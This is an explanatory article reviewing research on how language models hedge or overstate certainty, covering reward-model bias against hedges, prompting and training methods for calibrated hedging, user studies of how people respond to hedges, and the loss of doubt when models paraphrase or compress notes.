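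The gap in the data is small compared with the reward model's penalty, and it doesn't prove that people disliked the hedges themselves. If hedged answers are wrong more often, as Sadi and colleagues later found, raters who cared only about the facts would also reject more of them. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise the hedge, because spotting "I think" is easier than checking the answer.

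Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF. Two versions of GPT-3 without RLHF used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version with RLHF did the opposite. The Llama 2 chat models showed the same reversal compared with their base versions, but their developers had also fine-tuned them on example replies, so that comparison can't separate the effects of the two methods. All of these models are several generations old.

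*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites later work that found a preference for high certainty in another reward model and in a language model trained directly on preference pairs. But it also cites evidence that RLHF can improve the calibration of confidence stated in numbers, even while worsening the calibration of the model's word probabilities.

Hedges can also be scarce in the examples that teach models to follow instructions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* counted epistemic markers in 10,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Markers of confidence outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. In every dataset except Aya, more than half of the markers were neutral or ambiguous, so sorting those by hand could change the balance.

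A model's choice of hedge may also depend on which hedges are common in its training text. The study found that markers common in its text collections also tended to be common in models' replies. This is weak evidence about training, because words such as "could" are common almost everywhere. The differences between types of text are stronger evidence. "100%" was especially frequent in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people expressing complete certainty, while "50%" was much more frequent in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. A model trained on these texts could associate a level of certainty with a type of writing as well as with evidence.

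### Telling a model what a wrong answer costs

If scoring encourages guesses, a simple remedy is to state a different scoring rule in the prompt. I-CALM, the method from Zong and colleagues, does this without changing the model. The prompt has three parts:

- it asks for a confidence score with each answer;
- it offers 1 point for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives 0.4 for "I don't know";
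- it lists five principles, including telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

The points are only words in the prompt, and the model never receives them as training rewards. With a reward for abstaining, the threshold becomes

(penalty for a wrong answer + reward for abstaining) / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong answer).

This is 1.4 / 2, so answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 70%.

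Zong and colleagues tested three models on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. When a model abstained, they then required a best guess, as Moon did. The AUROC values below follow from their results, treating each abstention as a warning of error. "Confidence cutoff" means that they ranked a model's answers by its stated confidence and kept as many of the top ones as I-CALM had answered:

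| Model and method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Right answers withheld | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, told it may say "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 53% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, confidence cutoff | 56% | 32.3% | 18% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 19% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told it may say "I don't know" | 70% | 32.5% | 16% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confidence cutoff | 71% | 33.0% | 15% | 0.66 |
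| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 32.2% | 12% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, told it may say "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 99% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, confidence cutoff | 45% | 57.1% | 36% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% | 20% | 0.75 |

With an ordinary prompt, the models answered at least 96% of the questions and got 44% to 68% of those answers wrong. I-CALM lowered the error rate among the answers a user would see by getting the models to withhold some answers. Their accuracy on all questions, including forced guesses, changed little. The abstentions tracked correctness to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.75. This is well above the 0.56 for unprompted hedges in Sadi and colleagues' study, though the models and questions were different.

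Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM, a longer prompt, improved the quality of abstention by an average of 28.7% over asking for a confidence score and discarding the answers with the lowest scores. They measure quality as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Most of the average comes from Llama, which improved by 78%, while GPT-5 mini got 8% worse. Averaging the models' quality scores before comparing the two methods gives an improvement of 21%.

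Every part of the prompt helped GPT-5 mini. Without the points, it answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. When the prompt didn't ask for a confidence score, the share it answered fell to 25%, and it withheld many more right answers. The principles reduced the share it answered from 68% to 56%, and most of the additional answers it withheld were wrong.

The prompt also worked fairly well when Zong and colleagues tried it with five models on three sets of factual questions. The full version separated right from wrong answers better than simpler versions in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. All three sets contain short questions with a single answer, so the prompt may not work as well on long replies that mix reliable and doubtful claims.

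### Does the model do the arithmetic?

A model that followed the scoring rule exactly should respond strongly to a change in the penalty. Zong and colleagues tested this by making one of the payoffs 100 times larger. Their starting figures match the version of the prompt without the five principles. The published coverage column doesn't fit the other results, so the coverage below comes from the error rates and the shares of right and wrong answers withheld:

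| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Answering pays above | Questions GPT-5 mini answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | about 69% | 41.8% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | about 75% | 44.5% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | about 69% | 42.5% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | never | about 43% | 28.5% |

When the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points instead of 1, GPT-5 mini should have answered only if it was almost certain. It answered about as often as before, and 42.5% of its answers were still wrong. When abstaining earned 40 points and answering earned at most 1, it should never have answered, but it answered more than 40% of the questions.

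The model evidently didn't calculate the threshold. It reacted much more to a large reward for saying "I don't know" than to a large penalty for an error, perhaps because the reward draws attention to that option. Moon also found that wording affected abstention far more than a stated threshold did. A developer who wants a particular error rate would therefore do better to adjust the prompt on questions with known answers than to rely on the formula.

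### Asking for reflection, or training on hedges

Two methods from 2025 try to make a model's hedges match its confidence. *MetaFaith* uses prompts that ask the model to reflect on its uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues fine-tune the model instead. They sample several answers to a question, measure how well the answers agree, and add a matching hedge to the training example. If seven of ten answers are 1911, the example might read "It was probably 1911."

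Liu and colleagues compared both with their own method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), on ten sets of questions. They measured faithful calibration with a version of the usual score that corrects for models whose confidence covers only a narrow range (1 is still a perfect score):

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: score | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: score | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
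|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedges | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, confidence in numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, numbers rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The MetaFaith prompt needed no training, but its gains were modest and accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. For Qwen, about 70% of the average gain came from one set of questions, on which the original model scored only 0.07, and the prompt lowered Qwen's score on two other sets. Liu and Cohan had also found that a prompt of this kind could make a model's hedges less distinct from one another.

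Fine-tuning on hedges left Llama's accuracy unchanged but reduced Qwen's by 17 points. Liu and colleagues say the fine-tuning works mainly on questions similar to the training set, PopQA, but their scores don't clearly support this. Qwen improved by only 0.04 on PopQA and by more on eight of the other nine sets. The developers of a competing method ran these comparisons, so independent tests could give different results.

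Neither method directly targets correctness, so errors that a model repeats in every sample would stay unhedged. Better faithful calibration can help with errors where the samples disagree, but these scores alone don't show how many such errors there are.

### Rewarding a model for judging its own confidence

RLMF trains on confidence in numbers first and adds hedges afterwards. Liu and colleagues used these steps:

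1. Teach the model to give a confidence score after each sentence.
2. Have it answer the PopQA training questions and rate from 0 to 100 how well its hedges match its confidence. Keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.
3. Sample a group of replies to each question. Estimate intrinsic confidence from how consistent they are, and reward replies whose stated scores are close to it. Add smaller rewards for correct answers, for confidence that fits correctness, and for the right format.
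4. Ask the model what share of its scores are close enough to its intrinsic confidence. Give good replies more weight if this self-assessment is accurate.
5. After training, have another language model turn the scores into hedges that suit the reader and the subject.

The accuracy of the self-assessment in step 4 is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

Suppose four of five scores in a reply are close enough, so the actual share is 0.8. If the model predicts 0.5, Z is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. If the reply is more faithful than the average in its group, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 + Z, or 1.91. A perfect prediction would give a factor of 2. Replies below the average get no extra weight.

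A fairly poor prediction therefore brings only a small penalty, and every good reply gets between one and two times the usual weight. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning removes this factor completely, so it can't separate the benefit of accurate self-assessment from the benefit of giving faithfulness more weight. A run with a fixed factor of 2 would be a better comparison.

The benefit also varied by model. Liu and colleagues report gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 63% for Qwen and about 9% for Llama. Ordinary reinforcement learning by itself produced most of Llama's improvement in both faithfulness and accuracy.

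RLMF carried over well to other tasks. Both models trained only on PopQA but scored at least 0.81 on each of the ten sets, which included mathematics. Training on any of three other datasets instead gave average scores of 0.80 or 0.81. However, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of examples in step 2. Qwen's accuracy fell to 23% with randomly chosen questions, compared with 57% with the selected ones.

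The final hedges were also more varied than those from fine-tuning. Human raters preferred them in 95% to 98% of comparisons for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. Variety matters in long replies, where "it is probably" in every sentence would be tiresome.

Commercial models did worse on faithfulness even with the MetaFaith prompt, with GPT-5 scoring 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 0.70. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 78% of the time and the trained Llama 41%, so a user who cares mainly about correct answers would still be better off with Gemini.

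It is less clear whether RLMF makes hedges better warnings of error. It may, because the training includes a small reward for confidence that matches correctness. But the main score compares stated confidence with intrinsic confidence, and the Brier score that Liu and colleagues also report compares intrinsic confidence with correctness. Neither directly measures how often hedged answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues could check this by calculating hedge precision, hedge recall and AUROC from the same replies.

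### Learning to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning

Li and colleagues tried to improve abstention without teaching it directly. They first trained a model to compare two attempts at the same maths problem and label one as more trustworthy, or both as good or both as bad. The 70,352 training comparisons, labelled by a larger model, included cases where a small model got the right answer and a larger one did not. They then gave the model ordinary maths training.

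For a model with 14 billion parameters, this raised the F1 score for abstention by 5.6 points over the usual training and maths accuracy by 2.2 points. F1 combines precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, with recall, the share of questions needing abstention on which the model abstained. After the usual training, recall was only 45% with an ordinary prompt. In a 32-billion-parameter model that had no reinforcement learning, adding comparisons to the same fine-tuning produced a gain of just 1.1 points with an ordinary prompt, but 5.1 points with a prompt that mentioned abstention.

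AbstentionBench, the abstention test, includes many questions outside mathematics, so what the model learned seems to have carried over to other subjects. But the test's questions that call for abstention are ones nobody could answer as asked, so the result doesn't show whether the model became more likely to say "I don't know" about an answerable question it would get wrong. It also provides no evidence about hedged answers.

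### Rewriting answers to match how often they are right

Another approach edits the hedges in a model's answers without changing the model. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, set the wording to match how often similar answers are correct. Of the methods that change hedges, theirs uses correctness most directly.

In the version that worked best, the method samples 20 replies to a question and groups them by meaning. It keeps the first reply from the largest group and takes the share of replies in that group as the starting confidence. A formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong then corrects this number:

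corrected confidence = σ(w × log(m / (1 − m)) + b).

Here m is the starting confidence, σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, and w and b come from the marked answers. If 16 of 20 replies agree, m is 0.8. With w = 0.5 and b = −0.3, the corrected confidence is about 0.6. The method then looks up five phrases that readers would take to mean roughly that level of confidence, and a language model uses them to rewrite the reply.

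Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on three sets of questions, using 30% of each set to fit the formula and the rest to test it. The calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59%. When they fitted the formula on one set and used it on another, the error still fell by 30% to 62%. Simply telling a model to hedge gave a higher error. They also report large improvements in "faithfulness", by which they mean how well the wording fits the correct outcome, not the model's intrinsic confidence.

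Models often sound too sure, so a formula that lowers confidence everywhere can reduce calibration error on many kinds of questions. This may partly explain the good results on new question sets. Yeh and colleagues found that a formula from another set sometimes worked better than one from the set being tested. They attribute this to a stronger bias in the same direction in the other set. A model that was too cautious on a new task would need a different correction.

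The method also takes much more computing, because it samples 20 replies instead of writing one, and someone has to mark answers to fit the formula. The rewriting is meant to keep the original answer, so accuracy should stay about the same, though an editing model can still change what a reply says. Yeh and colleagues found that the phrase lookup preserved content about as well as rewriting without it.

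Yeh and colleagues also used three small language models instead of human readers to measure how confident the wording sounded. They checked these models against human ratings, but did not test whether people made better judgments with the rewritten replies.

As long as w is positive, the formula doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so it can't make a weak signal better at finding errors. Any such improvement has to come from the agreement between samples.

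Errors that a model repeats in every sample remain hard to flag. Suppose that for each of 100 questions, all 20 replies give the same answer, and 85 of the 100 answers are right. The formula has to give all 100 the same confidence, ideally about 85%. Every answer then carries a mild hedge, which a model trained only to match its own consistency would leave out, but a reader still can't tell which answers to check.

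## What happens to a hedge after it is written?

A hedge can prevent a mistake only if the person or program that receives the answer takes the hedge into account. People deciding whether to accept an answer do respond to hedges, but they can't tell a justified hedge from a misplaced one, so false alarms may make them trust good answers less. Programs that shorten answers and store them for later often keep the claim but drop the hedge, and so store a guess as a fact.

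### Hedges on the right turns and the wrong ones

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studnied how people react to hedges in a two-partner puzzle. The human helper sees a target pattern of four pieces, while the AI worker sees 24 similar pieces but not the target. If the helper asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the worker may place the wrong one without either partner noticing.

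The 210 participants didn't play the game themselves. They read recorded games up to one of the worker's messages and judged, from the helper's side, whether the worker had picked the right piece. They then chose whether to proceed, have the piece changed, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions:

- the worker's original message;
- the same message with an exact description of the piece it had placed;
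- the description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong placements and on none of the correct ones;
- the description, plus a hedge wherever the model's own uncertainty was above a threshold;
- the original message with a view of the board.

The researchers had to write the hedges themselves. When they replayed the turns with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the models gave a general hedge less than 1% of the time.

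The last column below follows from the other two and from the worker's accuracy, which was only about 36%. It counts accepting a correct piece or not accepting a wrong one as a right decision:

| Version | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 67% |
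| Description, model's own hedges | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message, board visible | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all. Adding the description alone cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points, a significant difference, without reducing acceptance of correct ones. People could compare the description with the instruction, much as "If you mean Geronimo" lets a user see what a model has assumed.

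Perfectly placed hedges further reduced acceptance of the wrong turns that carried them, from 59% with the description alone to 34% (p = 0.014 after correction for multiple tests). Acceptance of correct turns fell from 79% to 74%, which was not significant. But no real system could place hedges this way, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong.

The model's own uncertainty produced hedges on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, a precision of 69%. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of turn:

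| Turn | Description only | Description and model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Correct, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Correct, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

If we take these figures at face value, the hedges stopped people from accepting about 4.6 of the 29 wrong placements and about 4.9 of the 13 correct ones. People also accepted slightly more of the unhedged errors, perhaps because they now took a missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

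None of these differences in acceptance is firmly established. The fall on hedged errors was not significant (p = 0.22), and neither was the 18-point fall on all correct turns (p = 0.09). Poelitz and colleagues report the drop from 87% to 49% only descriptively. However, the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong placements was significantly smaller, by 27 points, with the model's own hedges than with perfectly placed ones.

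A precision of 69% is also only slightly better than chance. About 64% of the placements were wrong, so random hedges would have had about the same precision. The hedges in Sadi and colleagues' data carried more information, because their precision was 64% when only 44% of the answers were wrong. The puzzle experiment therefore shows how people handle nearly random hedges, and people might do better with moderately informative ones.

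A false alarm uses up only one turn if the participant asks a question about the correct piece, but it creates an error if they replace the piece. With the model's own hedges, participants asked for an explanation or gave a more specific instruction on 29% of turns, and asked for a different piece on 17%.

Participants made their worst decisions with the original message but rated the interaction smoothest with it, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 with perfectly placed hedges. Training on ratings like these could teach a model to leave out useful hedges, as could training on preference data in which raters rejected hedged texts more often.

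### Why random hedges once raised accuracy

An older experiment shows that even uninformative hedges can help. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023 and selected them so that half were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, whether or not they were right. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but...".

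First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the system, from 80.9% to 74.8%, and significantly raised the accuracy of their final answers, from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. But the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the study is only weak evidence that the first person works better. Poelitz and colleagues cite the study as finding no gain in accuracy, but it did find one for first-person hedges.

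Random hedges can make people more careful, even though they don't indicate which answers to doubt. Participants could search the web, and those who never saw the system got 74.2% of the questions right, while the system got 50%, so almost anything that sent people to other sources would have improved their answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching for themselves on 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Their accuracy was about the same on both, which suggests that the hedges made them more cautious in general.

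False alarms also did little harm here. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92% to 89% when the system was right, and raised it from 44% to 52% when it was wrong. A participant with a web browser can check a doubtful answer and then accept it, whereas most participants in the puzzle study couldn't see the board. If a system is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers.

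How much people rely on an answer also depends on how it is worded. In a trivia task, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on 4% of answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% of those that opened with "I believe it's" and 88% of those that opened with "I'm sure it's".

### Rewriting can remove the doubt

A language model may also rewrite an answer before anyone reads it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, rewrite the scientific ones as news, and simplify the medical ones for patients. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a chest X-ray finding, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

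A judge model compared each rewrite with its source and decided which sounded more certain. Certainty changed in 37.5% to 75% of the scientific rewrites and 12.5% to 38% of the medical ones, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Increases were most common among the least certain sentences, and four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of such sentences in the scientific set.

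The exact rates depend on the judge, and human raters agreed only weakly about which text sounded more certain. Still, the judge matched the raters' average better than a typical single rater did.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, still raised certainty in 17% of single paraphrases. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve certainty, increases and decreases became about equally common, but roughly 40% of the scientific rewrites still changed the level of certainty.

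Informal hedges may be the most likely to disappear when text is summarized. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos tended to drop conversational hedges, while formal ones stayed about as common or became slightly more common. "I'm not sure" and "I think" are also conversational, but the result may not carry over to English.

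### Which wording survives compression?

Memory systems for AI agents have to fit many facts into a small space, and a hedge is an easy thing to cut. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether the survival of a doubt depends on how the note expresses it. The test had four steps:

1. Write 60 plain claims, and give each one a source and a status such as "unconfirmed".
2. Write each claim in two forms, with the source and status either in brackets or on labelled lines.
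3. Mix the claim with the same filler notes each time, and have a Claude model compress all eight notes to at most 25 words, or at most 12.
4. Show the result to a model that doesn't know which form the note had. It decides whether the memory presents the claim as fact, presents it with some doubt or leaves it out.

With labelled lines, 30.3% of Haiku 4.5's memories kept the doubt, compared with 14.4% with brackets. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, registered a prediction and repeated the test on Haiku, where labelled lines again did better by about 16 percentage points.

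Labelled lines differ from brackets in several ways, so Kwon tested four more forms. The examples here are invented, and the percentages for the four extra forms follow from the differences that Kwon reports:

| Form of the note | Doubt survived, Haiku 4.5 | Doubt survived, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Launch is 3 June. This came from Ana. It is unconfirmed." | 34% | 54% |
| "Launch is 3 June / SOURCE: Ana / CERTAINTY: unconfirmed" | 30% | 56% |
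| "Launch is 3 June. Per Ana; unconfirmed." | 21% | 54% |
| "Launch is 3 June / from Ana / unconfirmed" | 21% | 43% |
| "Launch is 3 June (per Ana; unconfirmed). Filed with the rest." | 15% | 31% |
| "Launch is 3 June (per Ana; unconfirmed)." | 14% | 41% |

Full sentences and labelled lines did best overall, with no detectable difference between them. Adding the labels helped both models, but padding the note to make it longer did not help either one. Padding appeared to hurt Sonnet, but that result is doubtful because the rule-based FACTWASH detector showed the opposite.

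When Haiku was limited to 25 words, it stored 28% of the bracketed claims as plain facts and dropped 52%, compared with 11% and 45% of the labelled claims. Dropping a claim is often safer than storing it as a fact, since a wrong note can do more harm than an empty one. If a model's own hedges were treated the same way, 100 hedged wrong answers would leave about 28 false "facts" in memory with brackets and 11 with labels.

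However, Kwon tested doubts about what other people had said, not a model's doubts about its own answers. One person wrote all the notes, both compressors came from Anthropic, and the advantage was small when the models had more room. Labelled lines also did poorly when two sources disagreed, because the format had space for only one source.

### A judge that discarded its clearest verdicts

A bug made an early version of Kwon's test exaggerate the benefit of labels. The judge had to return its verdict and the phrase that expressed doubt in JSON, a strict data format. If a memory contained two such phrases, the judge listed both where the format allowed one. The program then couldn't read the reply and recorded no verdict, and the scorer counted the doubt as lost.

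The fault affected 6% of the trials, and these were the memories in which the doubt had survived most clearly. More of them came from bracketed notes, so the labelled form appeared to have an advantage of 9.3 points. When Kwon fixed the fault and ran the same test again, the advantage was 4.0 points. (This version used only ten claims and included easier word limits, so the figures aren't comparable with the later ones.)

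The same fault could easily distort a study of hedged answers. "I cannot recall exactly, but I think it was 1911" contains two hedges, so a judge might well list both. If the scorer counted that reply as unhedged, the hedge count would leave out the most openly doubtful answers. A safer design keeps every raw reply and counts unreadable verdicts separately. Kwon's later program does this. It needed a backup method to read 33 of 4,104 replies, but it recovered a verdict from all of them.

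Phrase matching can also miss doubt in a labelled note. The line "CERTAINTY: hedged" marks doubt explicitly but contains no word from a typical list of hedges. In a small pilot, Kwon's word-based detector found doubt in only five of ten labelled memories, although all ten still had their labels.

A program can instead check such a record directly. Kwon's rules reject it if the source text contains a hedge but the certainty line reads "asserted", or if the source text names a speaker but the source line is empty. The program still needs a word list to find hedges in the source text, so a record that marks a guess as "asserted" will pass if the list lacks the hedge's wording.
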